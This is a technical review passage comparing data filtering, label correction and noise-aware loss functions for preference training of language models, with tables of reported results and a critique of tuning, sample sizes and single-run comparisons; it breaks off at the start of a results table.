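The results differ because the formula that generated the near-tie errors made them more likely on low-confidence pairs. When 20% of the summary labels were wrong, pairs with 60% confidence had a 39% chance of error, compared with 18% at 80% confidence and 4% at 95%. The filter therefore removed the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. Uniform flips are equally common at every level of confidence, so filtering shrank the dataset without changing the error rate.

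Filtering can still catch random flips. A filter that compared each label with the reward model's preference would have caught every one, because that model defined the right answers. For the same reason, the successes overstate how well filtering would work in practice. The filter used the true score gaps, which a developer has to estimate with an imperfect model. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering was the most effective remedy, but they compared it only with a higher β and more dropout, not with a noise-aware loss.

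### Curating a mixture of datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, kept the training method fixed and varied the data. They used DPO to train eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five public datasets, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets. They then tested the models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. All eight models had their highest average score when trained on TuluDPO, a general-purpose collection of about 270,000 pairs.

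They then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled each prompt's quality, difficulty and type of task, and a smaller reward model scored both answers. The selection had four steps:

1. Keep pairs with a good or excellent prompt that isn't very easy, and with a chosen answer that scores higher than the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the pairs whose chosen answers have the lowest scores, with a much stricter cutoff for the dataset that contains only code.
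3. Remove repeated prompts.
4. Add back pairs for tasks that the filters had cut too heavily, such as mathematics, coding and information seeking.

The resulting dataset has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO. All eight models scored higher when trained on it than when trained on TuluDPO, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average across the benchmarks. The table shows results for the two main models and for versions that omit parts of the recipe.

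| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO without misordered pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Mixture filtered only by answer order | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Mixture filtered only by prompt quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Removing the pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response higher is the step closest to correcting label noise. It improved results for all five datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On TuluDPO, it accounts for just under half of UltraMix's lead. But a mixture filtered only in this way did worse than unfiltered TuluDPO. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of data matters, but weaker evidence that wrong labels are the reason.

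Most of the benchmarks have fixed answers, which avoids the common weakness of depending on a judge that might share the filter's biases. The DPO settings for the two main models came from TuluDPO's developers and should therefore have favored the baseline. However, a higher score on mathematics or coding questions doesn't show that people would prefer the model's answers. Djuhera and colleagues also didn't test whether a noise-aware loss could have produced the same gain on the unfiltered data.

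They did test a filter based on score gaps on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered the average score by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair in which the chosen answer scored higher raised it by 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. The losses from keeping only large gaps conflict with the benefit that Gao and colleagues found from keeping confident pairs. Their experiment was designed so that near-ties had the most errors, whereas in collected data, a filter on gaps may mostly discard useful pairs.

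### Cleaning and noise-aware losses on the same data

The most direct test is to train one model on cleaned data with an ordinary loss and another on the original data with a noise-aware loss. Yeh and Li did both with labels as collected. They cleaned the data using removal by committee, and for the noise-aware loss they used rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate. The table again shows average rewards for Llama 3 8B.

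| Dataset | DPO, uncleaned | rDPO, uncleaned | DPO, cleaned | rDPO, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 4.24 | 7.29 | 5.39 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.66 | 4.25 | 3.79 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 4.90 | 8.48 | 6.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.81 | 6.83 | 6.16 |

Cleaning helped on every dataset, and rDPO did worse than DPO on every dataset, with or without cleaning. This is some of the best evidence for the data-first view, but the comparison isn't fair. Yeh and Li trained with both losses at β = 0.1 and don't report the flip rate they used for rDPO. Setting that rate too high can seriously harm rDPO's performance. Reward models also selected the cleaned data and a reward model scored the results, so any bias these models share would favor cleaning. Two other reward models mostly gave the same ranking, although one scored the model trained on cleaned UltraFeedback slightly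 below the one trained on the uncleaned data.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, compared the two approaches on data with added flips. Their method, PerpCorrect, reverses suspect labels in four steps:

1. Train a separate copy of the model on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be correct.
2. For each pair in the noisy data, compute how much more surprising the copy finds the chosen answer than the rejected one. The measure is the difference in log perplexity, where perplexity reflects the average improbability of a text's tokens.
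3. Fit two bell curves to these differences, one for correct labels and one for reversed labels, and use the point where they cross as the threshold.
4. Retrain the copy on the clearest cases from both groups, repeat the measurement, and finally reverse every label on the wrong side of the threshold.

The next table shows preference accuracy after uniform flips.

| Model and data | Flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PerpCorrect, then DPO |
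|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH | 20% | 82.6% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Golden HH | 40% | 53.2% | 65.6% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| Phi-2, OASST1 | 20% | 62.6% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 69.0% |
| Phi-2, OASST1 | 40% | 52.4% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 68.5% |

PerpCorrect is ahead in every row, even though uniform flips are the type of noise that suits rDPO best. Its lead over rDPO is 1 point in the first row but more than 23 in the last. Its accuracy depends heavily on the number of clean pairs. In a separate test on Golden HH with 40% of labels flipped, PerpCorrect reached 95.4% with 50 clean pairs but only 88.3% with 20, which is below rDPO. Kong and colleagues report no win rates, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy would carry over to the models' own answers.

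Cleaning the labels before training with rDPO changed its accuracy by between −0.7 and +5.3 points, with the largest gain when 40% of the labels were flipped. When 10% to 30% were flipped, plain DPO did better than rDPO on the cleaned labels. So once the labels are mostly right, correcting the loss for the remaining errors may not be worthwhile.

The two approaches can overlap. *ROPO* filters pairs by their loss during training, and *PLC-DPO* treats each pair as correctly labeled, reversed or tied, depending on the policy's margins.

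### When the answer key is wrong

More evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem and a program checks its answer against a reference. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) first re-examined data behind earlier claims that this training tolerates wrong references. They found that 16% of the supposedly wrong references were correct or possibly correct. After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with half of the references wrong, and compared the standard algorithm, GRPO, with five modified ones.

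None of the five methods gained more than 2 points over GRPO on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. Only one of the five, PGFC, was designed specifically for noisy rewards, and it did no better even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. PGFC assumes that errors occur independently of the question, but here the wrong references came from a model's mistakes, so they depended on the question.

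Errors in a published dataset had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. A second person checked each correction. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals, and PGFC didn't consistently reduce the gap. Careful human correction helped, but an automatic filter might not have helped as much.

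These results carry over only partly to preferences. A reversed preference label does limited damage if many similar pairs have correct labels. When a reference answer is wrong, a correct solution gets no credit and one that repeats the mistake gets full credit. In the mathematics experiment, the references repeated mistakes that the model already tended to make, so training readily rewarded those mistakes and provided little incentive to search for the right solution. The error rates aren't comparable either. If half of all two-way preference labels are flipped at random, no information remains, whereas half of the mathematics problems still had correct references.

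The larger difference is that people can check whether a database query is correct, but a preference label that reflects taste has no correct version to restore.

### Objections to filtering

A filter passes its judge's biases on to the data. Suppose that annotators choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and that the judge disagrees with half of the labels that favor the shorter answer but only a fifth of those that favor the longer one. If the pairs it disagrees with are removed, the longer answer wins in 66% of the rest. Any loss will then teach the policy a stronger preference for length than the annotators had. Using several judges helps only if they have different biases. A judge may also have learned from the labels it is supposed to check. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used, for example, was trained on UltraFeedback, one of their five datasets.

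A filter can treat a minority's preference as a mistake, just as a loss that gives suspect pairs less weight can. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. This objection is serious if most disagreement comes from differences in taste, as Zhang and colleagues concluded. Removing near-ties causes a milder version of the problem, because it deletes the pairs that would teach the policy to be indifferent between similarly good responses.

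Finally, cleaning still requires a noise model. A filter on score gaps assumes that errors fall mainly on near-ties. PerpCorrect assumes that correct and reversed labels form two mirror-image bell curves, and it estimates the share of reversed labels from the curves' relative sizes. A noise-aware loss similarly needs a value for ε. A near-tie falls between the two curves, so PerpCorrect classifies it as correct or reversed even though it is neither.

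A filter that removes a fixed share of the data also requires tuning that share. Yeh and Li tested a filter that trains eight models on a dataset, averages their score gaps for each pair, and removes the pairs whose labels agree least with those averages. Removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of UltraFeedback gave average rewards of 3.99, 3.89, 3.84 and 3.73, all below the 4.11 for the uncleaned data.

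## Whether the gains appear without added errors and against strong baselines

Many of the experiments described so far used labels that the experimenters had deliberately reversed, but developers start with labels as collected. Papers on noise-aware losses usually also test unaltered labels, often in the zero-noise column of a larger table, and most report that the new loss helps there. However, the results have depended heavily on who ran the comparison.

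### Results on labels as collected

The first two rows of the table show improvements in win rate over the model before preference training. The other rows show win rates. Figures are comparable only within a row. The DPO-PRO figures for UltraFeedback come from the best of its three settings.

| Experiment | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues: HH, GPT-2 large | 22.2 | 18.3 | 24.3 | – | – |
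| Chowdhury and colleagues: HH, Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues: HH, Pythia 2.8B | 54.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 56.7 | IPO 50.8 |
| Wu and colleagues: Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 53.5 | 60.5 | 63.7 | – |
| *ROPO*: UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 90.6 | 76.3 | 87.0 | – | ROPO 91.1 |
| *ROPO*: Alpaca Comparison, Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 65.1 | 68.5 | – | ROPO 75.4 |
| *ROPO*: TL;DR, Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 59.4 | 62.4 | – | ROPO 79.0 |
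| *ROPO*: UltraFeedback, Llama 2 7B | 60.5 | 54.0 | 57.8 | – | ROPO 68.9 |
| *ROPO*: Alpaca Comparison, Llama 2 7B | 51.1 | 52.2 | 49.8 | – | ROPO 55.9 |
| *ROPO*: TL;DR, Llama 2 7B | 56.8 | 52.2 | 54.8 | – | ROPO 78.8 |
| Kim and colleagues: UltraFeedback, reward model as judge | 29.8 | – | – | 29.4 | DPO-PRO 32.6 |
| Kim and colleagues: UltraFeedback, GPT-4o mini as judge | 43.8 | – | – | 44.9 | DPO-PRO 43.2 |
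| Kim and colleagues: reward design, Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | – | – | 40.0 | DPO-PRO 35.3 |

In three of the four papers, the new method comes first in every row. The exception is DPO-PRO, which leads only when the reward model judges the answers. When GPT-4o mini judged answers from the same models, Dr. DPO came first, DPO second, and all three DPO-PRO settings ranked below them. In the reward-design task, where a model writes reward functions for a maternal health program, plain DPO won easily and DPO-PRO came last.

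The size of rDPO's lead over DPO is unclear because Chowdhury and colleagues report percentage improvements without specifying whether they are percentage points or relative gains. If they are percentage points, rDPO beat DPO by 5.4 points on Llama 2. If they are relative gains and the starting model won, say, 40% of its comparisons, DPO would have won 58.3% and rDPO 60.5%, a lead of 2.2 points.

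The method of choosing ε also helped rDPO slightly. Chowdhury and colleagues picked 0.1 for rDPO using part of the test set, then ran cDPO at the same value without a separate search. The two losses use ε in opposite ways, so there is no reason to expect one value to suit both.

### Retests by other groups

rDPO is ahead of DPO in both of its inventors' experiments, but in only one of the table's eight retests by other groups. Yeh and Li also found that it earned lower rewards than DPO on all four of their datasets, which makes one win in twelve. cDPO, which is older than all four papers in the table, trails DPO in nine of ten rows.

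These counts overstate the evidence because experiments from the same paper share code, settings and judges. Still, three separate groups found rDPO worse than DPO on collected labels, and only one of them also found a case where rDPO was better.

Two of the papers also give formulas that raise doubts about whether they tested the right method. Kim and colleagues' formula for Dr. DPO has two signs reversed, so it would give the most weight to the least plausible labels, the opposite of what Dr. DPO does. If their code follows the formula, neither the 40.0% in the last row nor their results with added noise are evidence about Dr. DPO.

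The cDPO formula in *ROPO* swaps the two weights, so minimizing it would train the policy toward the rejected answer. This error is probably just a misprint, because a policy trained that way should improve as more labels are randomly flipped, but cDPO's win rate on UltraFeedback with Mistral fell from 76% without flips to 59% with 40% of labels flipped.

### When rDPO's correction starts to help

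*ROPO* tested rDPO and DPO on six combinations of model and data at three levels of added noise. The difference between rDPO's and DPO's win rates shows a clear trend.

| Model and data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | −3.6 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca Comparison | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mistral 7B, TL;DR | −0.6 | −2.4 | +3.0 |
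| Llama 2 7B, UltraFeedback | −2.7 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca Comparison | −1.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TL;DR | −2.0 | +6.6 | +10.8 |

rDPO trails in all six cases on labels as collected, leads in three at 20% and leads in all six at 40%. Wu and colleagues' results with Pythia follow the same pattern, with rDPO 2.2 points behind DPO without flips and 4.5 ahead at 40%. The individual differences are mostly small enough to be chance, but the consistent direction is harder to dismiss. A loss can therefore resist added errors and still make a model worse on the data that a developer actually has.

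The comparison favored rDPO, because the experimenters retuned its ε for each dataset and noise level but kept DPO at the settings that had worked best without added flips. This extra tuning may explain some of rDPO's advantage at 40% noise, and it makes rDPO's deficit without added flips stronger evidence against the method.

That deficit may have arisen because the search for ε left out zero. rDPO with ε = 0 is the same as DPO, so a search that included zero should do about as well as DPO. The list of values in *ROPO* contains a typo, but it appears to run from 0.1 to 0.4, as Chowdhury and colleagues' list did. If so, every rDPO run was set to correct for at least one wrong label in ten.

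Making that assumption when it is false causes two problems. First, the correction magnifies random variation in the labels by 1 / (1 − 2ε), a factor of 1.25 at ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that, even when the assumed rate is right, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4. Second, the correction is too large for pairs whose labels nearly all agree.

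*ROPO* cites earlier estimates to suggest that 20–40% of the labels in these datasets are random errors. If so, rDPO should have performed best even before the experimenters flipped any labels. It did not, so either the labels contained fewer errors or the errors were not the uniform kind that rDPO corrects.

### Whether hidden errors explain the gains

In their developers' own tests, Dr. DPO and ROPO did better than DPO on labels as collected. Wu and colleagues infer from Dr. DPO's lead that the original dataset contains label errors, and *ROPO* draws the same conclusion from its own results. *ROPO* can point to the earlier estimates of 20–40%, but neither paper counts the errors in its own training data. The gains alone don't show that label errors were the cause, because a loss function can improve results for other reasons.

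Wu and colleagues' preference accuracies allow a rough check of why Dr. DPO led. If it led because it handled errors better, its lead should have grown quickly as the experimenters added more errors.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO's lead over DPO (points) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Dr. DPO's lead grew by about 0.3 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped. At that rate, errors already in the data would have to affect more than 80% of the labels to explain the 2.6-point lead before any were flipped. The relationship may not be linear, and existing errors may do more harm than random flips. But most of that initial lead probably has another cause, such as the way Dr. DPO pushes the policy toward certainty.

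Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows a similar pattern. They hid or replaced 5–15% of the tokens in the HH text to imitate ambiguous data. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO in preference accuracy was then 0.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 2.6 points on intact text. Because Dr. DPO stayed ahead throughout, they conclude that it handles ambiguity better than DPO, but making the pairs harder to tell apart didn't increase its lead.

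Kim and colleagues' zero-noise experiment on UltraFeedback separates the two explanations more cleanly, although they didn't design it for this. They replaced the dataset's original labels with the preferences of a reward model, Eurus-7B, and used the same model to judge the results. By that standard the training labels contained no errors, yet DPO-PRO at its mildest setting won 32.6% of comparisons to DPO's 29.8%. Correcting errors therefore can't explain the gain. If the 2.8-point difference is real, it came from restraining the policy's confidence, which a developer might also achieve by tuning.

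The reward-design labels were similar. GPT-4o mini compared each pair of reward functions ten times to produce a graded label, and later judged the trained models. Its repeated votes gave a fairly good estimate of its own preferences, so DPO-PRO's allowance for uncertain labels had little to correct. That may explain why DPO did best, though a gap of almost 20 points is surprisingly large for an unnecessary penalty to cause.

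*ROPO* provides another test by adding the parts of its method one at a time. On UltraFeedback with Mistral and no added label flips, the noise-aware loss alone had a win rate of 89.2%, below DPO's 90.6%. Filtering out suspect pairs raised this to 89.4%, and adding new answers sampled from the policy raised it to 91.1%. On these labels, the two parts that deal with label errors gave no gain over DPO, and the small final lead depended on extra training data. However, the DPO figure is the published result for Zephyr, an existing model, so the training recipes may differ in other ways.

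The strongest evidence of a gain on collected labels comes from the TL;DR summaries, where ROPO beat DPO by 16 points with Mistral and by 22 with Llama 2. Llama 2 trained with ROPO already led by 74% to 49% after one pass through the data. ROPO alternates between training and filtering, so its lead at that stage probably came mostly from the loss. Wu and colleagues also found their largest gains on this dataset, apparently without flipping any labels. They compared DPO and Dr. DPO at five sampling temperatures. Higher temperatures make the model's word choices more random.

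| Sampling temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.1% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 62.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 63.9% | 27.8% |

Two groups working with different models found that discounting suspect pairs in the loss works much better on summaries. *ROPO* suggests that errors do more damage in summarization because it is a more objective task than dialogue. Its tests fit this explanation, since stronger discounting helped on summaries and weaker discounting helped on dialogue.

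But if random label errors were the main problem in TL;DR, rDPO should have helped there too, and it trailed DPO with both models. The errors may cluster in ways that rDPO can't handle. Or a more decisive policy may write summaries that GPT-4 rates highly for other reasons, such as their length. A poorly tuned baseline is less likely to explain ROPO's lead, because the experimenters searched over DPO's β and learning rate. Wu and colleagues, however, took their DPO settings from earlier work. A comparison with length held constant would help decide between these explanations.

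### A higher score with more wrong labels

Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate on HH with Pythia rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% of them flipped. rDPO's also rose, from 52.2% to 53.5%.

Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a temperature setting of 0.7, and the anomaly remained.

| Method | First evaluation, 0% flipped | Temperature 0.7, 0% flipped | Temperature 0.7, 40% flipped |
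|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
| cDPO | 51.5% | 48.0% | 46.1% |
| IPO | 50.8% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 56.7% | 53.6% | 56.7% |

At this temperature, only cDPO did worse with 40% of its labels flipped. If the experimenters evaluated the same trained models both times, unlucky judgments probably don't explain the anomaly. But one training run may have happened to go unusually well, and Wu and colleagues would have had to train the models again to find out.

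The higher score at 40% could also have a less random cause. Flipping labels slows DPO-style training, which may produce better answers if the standard run is too long or too aggressive to score well with the judge. In that case, the settings for the original labels were poor, and a shorter run on those labels might have done at least as well. This can't be the whole explanation, since DPO's own score fell from 54.4% to 49.0% in the first evaluation.

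The table also shows how fragile these rankings are. On labels as collected, IPO trailed DPO by 3.6 points in the first evaluation and led by 2.9 in the second. DPO's score changed by 6 points between evaluations, more than twice Dr. DPO's original 2.3-point lead over it. Dr. DPO stayed in first place, and its lead over DPO grew to 5.3 points. This makes its advantage over this particular DPO model more believable, but it is little evidence of how new models trained with either loss would compare.

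### Single runs, small tests and uneven tuning

None of the four papers reports repeated training runs or confidence intervals for its comparisons on collected labels. Chance in the selection of test prompts and in the outcome of each training run could therefore affect the results.

The first kind is easy to estimate. *ROPO* used 805 prompts for dialogue and 500 for summaries. For win rates near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about 5 points with 805 prompts and 6 with 500, if their results are independent. Using the same prompts for both methods probably reduces these margins somewhat. ROPO's leads on summaries are far larger than the margin of error. Its 8-point lead on UltraFeedback with Llama 2 also exceeds the margin, but its half-point lead with Mistral does not. Of rDPO's six deficits in the same paper, only the 3.6-point deficit on UltraFeedback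 with Mistral exceeds the margin of error, which is about 3 points there because win rates near 90% vary less.

Detecting a smaller lead takes a much larger test. Dr. DPO's 2.3-point lead on HH would exceed the margin of error only with about 3,600 prompts. The whole dataset for the reward-design task covers 190 prompts. If Kim and colleagues held out a fifth of them and made one comparison for each, the margin would be about 22 points, wider than the gap between DPO and DPO-PRO.

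Chance variation between training runs is harder to judge when each method is run only once, but it can easily produce an apparent winner. Suppose that five losses are equally good and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If an experimenter trains one model with each loss, the top-scoring model will beat the others by 2.9 points on average. Researchers don't choose which loss to propose this way, but they do choose among versions of their method, and a paper whose method came third is less likely to appear. This selection favors the proposed method in the original paper but not when someone else retests it, so its lead should shrink on a retest even if nobody has done anything wrong.

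Tuning gives new methods a further advantage. The table shows what each paper reports.

| Paper | DPO's own settings | Additional search for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One β and one learning rate | Four values of ε |
| Wu and colleagues | β = 0.1 in the main comparison | β' = 1 by default, other values tested separately |
| *ROPO* | Two values of β, five learning rates | Three values of α, three filter sizes |
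| Kim and colleagues | β = 0.25, one learning rate per task | Three values of ρ on UltraFeedback |

Only *ROPO* describes a search over DPO's learning rate, and it still tried at most 10 combinations of settings for DPO but up to 90 for ROPO. When Wu and colleagues tried a second β for DPO on HH, Dr. DPO's lead fell from 2.3 points to 1.3. To their credit, they set Dr. DPO's β' to 1 without much tuning, so their method had little chance to win through a longer search.

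If a new method has a useful setting that DPO lacks, tuning it for the comparison is fair, because developers who use the method can tune it too. The comparison is unfair if they could have gained as much by spending the same effort on DPO.

### Controlled comparisons

Larger studies of preference training tune the losses they compare to a similar degree. In an ICML 2026 paper, for example, Gorbatovski and colleagues swept β and the learning rate for the losses they compared. Losses differ in how strongly they update the policy, so a shared learning rate can make a good loss look bad. Their comparison covers general alternatives to DPO, such as IPO and SimPO, but not rDPO, Dr. DPO or ROPO. It is therefore a useful model for testing losses like these three, but it doesn't settle whether they work.

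Spangher and colleagues carried out about 3,500 training runs for a benchmark in 2025. They compared whole training methods, including reinforcement learning, and found DPO and IPO among the most consistent performers. IPO did worse than DPO in Wu and colleagues' first evaluation, which used a single β, and the contrast suggests that an untuned comparison can badly underrate a loss function. The benchmark wasn't designed to test whether modeling label errors helps, so it supports only the narrower point that tuned DPO is hard to beat.

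Li's 2026 study bears more directly on noise-aware losses because it tests 20 losses, including cDPO and a version of rDPO called RobustDPO. Li trained a model five times with each loss, changing the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. RobustDPO scored 1.1 points higher than DPO, and cDPO scored 1.0 points higher than DPO, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the study is too small to show that modeling label errors makes no difference.

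With a standard deviation of 2 points and five runs of each loss, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) = 1.26 points

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2.9 points in each direction, so RobustDPO's true effect could be anywhere from −1.8 to +4.0 points, and cDPO's from −1.9 to +3.9. That width is 2.31 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Li tested about 20 loss functions at once, and correcting for that would widen the intervals to about 5.5 points on either side.

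The next table leaves out that allowance and shows how likely such an experiment is to detect a gain of a given size at the usual 5% significance level.

| True gain | Chance of detecting it with five runs per loss | Runs per loss for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11% | 64 |
| 2 points | 29% | 17 |
| 3 points | 55% | 9 |
| 4 points | 79% | 6 |

Most developers would welcome a 2-point gain that takes one line of code, but an experiment of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. Li's results do provide evidence against large gains, because five runs would almost certainly have shown a 10-point improvement from DPO to RobustDPO under these conditions.

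The two positive differences aren't mild evidence for the losses either. cDPO discourages large margins and rDPO encourages them, so the same label errors are unlikely to make both better than DPO by the same amount. Li compared both with the same five DPO runs. If those runs happened to be slightly worse than usual, both losses would appear to gain about a point.

Li's study has other weaknesses that more runs wouldn't fix. It used default settings for each loss, so it can't show how RobustDPO would perform with a well-chosen ε or DPO with a well-chosen β. A bug in the handling of random seeds also means the standard deviations may not reflect the true variation between runs. If the runs were more alike than Li intended, the real intervals are wider than the ones above.

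Li's preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. A solution's correctness doesn't depend on an annotator's taste, and a program can often check the final answer. If Li's labels came from such a check, most of them were probably correct, and a noise-aware loss had few errors to correct. The labels in HH and TL;DR come from people who get tired, disagree and choose between near-ties, so a null result on mathematics may not apply to those datasets.

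## Whether more accurate reward models yield better policies

Most of the comparisons so far train the policy directly with the noise-aware loss. Developers who use the older two-step method can train the reward model with it instead. Judging a reward model by the policy it produces takes a full training run, so papers on noise-aware reward models mostly report accuracy or prediction error. Those measures matter to a developer only if reward models that score better on them also produce better policies.

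### Flipping, smoothing and margins

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt using labels as collected. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, changing only the order of the pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the ten models, calling the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on those labels. GPT-4's choices also tended to differ from such labels. On held-out data, they matched 16% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54% where the strength was near zero and 96% in the 500 pairs with the highest.

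Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful, which suggests that most of the original labels were wrong.

They combined three remedies: reversing suspect labels, smoothing them (the cDPO loss applied to reward scores) and adding an adaptive margin. The margin goes inside the loss,

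−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − strength )

so the reward model has to put a wider gap between answers that clearly differ. The formula in the paper has the margin outside σ, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint.

Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train policies with PPO, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers. All four combinations of remedies beat the ordinary reward model, clearly on harmful prompts and less clearly on 100 ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts were noisier. But one of the four combinations only added the margin and changed no labels, so correcting labels can't be the whole explanation.

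### How noisy test labels hide a gain

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models against the original held-out labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. The ordinary and margin-only models did best on the original labels but fluctuated widely on the other two sets. The models with corrected or smoothed labels were steady on all three. A developer who looked only at the original labels would have chosen a model that had partly learned the labeling errors.

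Even errors that favor no model make progress harder to see. If a reward model's true accuracy is a and a share ε of the test labels is reversed at random, its measured accuracy is

(1 − ε) · a + ε · (1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · a

With a quarter of the labels reversed, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65% and one with 85% scores 67.5%, so a 5-point gain shrinks to 2.5 points. A perfect reward model would score 75%. With separate test sets, the 5-point gain would exceed the margin of error with about 440 pairs per model, but the 2.5-point gain would need about 2,750.

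Measured gains could shrink more on some datasets. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed 63% of the time on average. If the researchers were always right, a 5-point gain would appear as 1.3 points. This is an extreme case, because the researchers surely made some mistakes.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. If they fall mainly on near-ties, measured accuracy reflects almost all of a gain on clear-cut pairs. If the training and test labels share the same mistakes, the ranking of two models can reverse. Suppose annotators wrongly chose the longer answer on 10% of pairs, and two reward models differ only in that one has learned to make the same errors. The other model is 10 points more accurate on the correct labels but scores 10 points lower on the test labels.

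### Dropping labels that don't fit their neighbors

Pan and colleagues designed their optimal-transport method, SelectiveRM, for errors that vary with content. Its reward model scores single answers rather than pairs, and tries to predict whether each answer was labeled good or bad.

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one collection to another. Here, one collection contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same answers with the model's predictions. Matching answer i's label to answer j's prediction costs

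squared distance between the two answers' embeddings + loss between label i and prediction j

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. A label therefore matches well if the model makes a compatible prediction for some similar answer. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the part that matches worst. For example, if a polite refusal has the label "bad" but the model rates dozens of nearly identical refusals as good, that label has no good match and drops out of the update. SelectiveRM repeats the matching as the model learns. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags, and acknowledge that the method may fail when errors form a consistent pattern.

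In a follow-up, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, assumed that the developer also has a few labels known to be correct. CleanRM first trains a small network to estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer was marked bad, and ν, the chance that a bad one was marked good. With a recorded label r of 1 for good and 0 for bad, the estimate of the true label is

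(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded "good" becomes 1.17 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.5. These values average out to the true labels if μ and ν are right, though they aren't valid labels themselves. CleanRM uses optimal transport to adjust μ and ν until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar answers.

It then trains the reward model with a corrected loss. With ℓ₁ for the loss if the answer is good and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is bad, the loss for a recorded "good" is

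[ (1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀ ] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the loss for a recorded "bad" swaps the roles of μ and ν and of the two losses. When both rates equal ε, this is the rDPO correction. CleanRM therefore extends rDPO to error rates that differ between answers and between directions. The clean labels supply the information that noisy labels alone can't, namely whether a split in the labels reflects errors or real uncertainty.

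### Results with added flips

Both papers used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. The experimenters converted ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm into good and bad labels, then flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. For SelectiveRM, they flipped 20% of the training labels. For CleanRM, they made the chance of a flip depend on the answer and set aside 5% of the training data as clean labels. Both methods trained a small network on top of an existing reward model, which already contained much of the knowledge about good answers.

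The table gives R², the share of the variation in test labels that the predictions explain. A model that predicted the average for every answer would get zero.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
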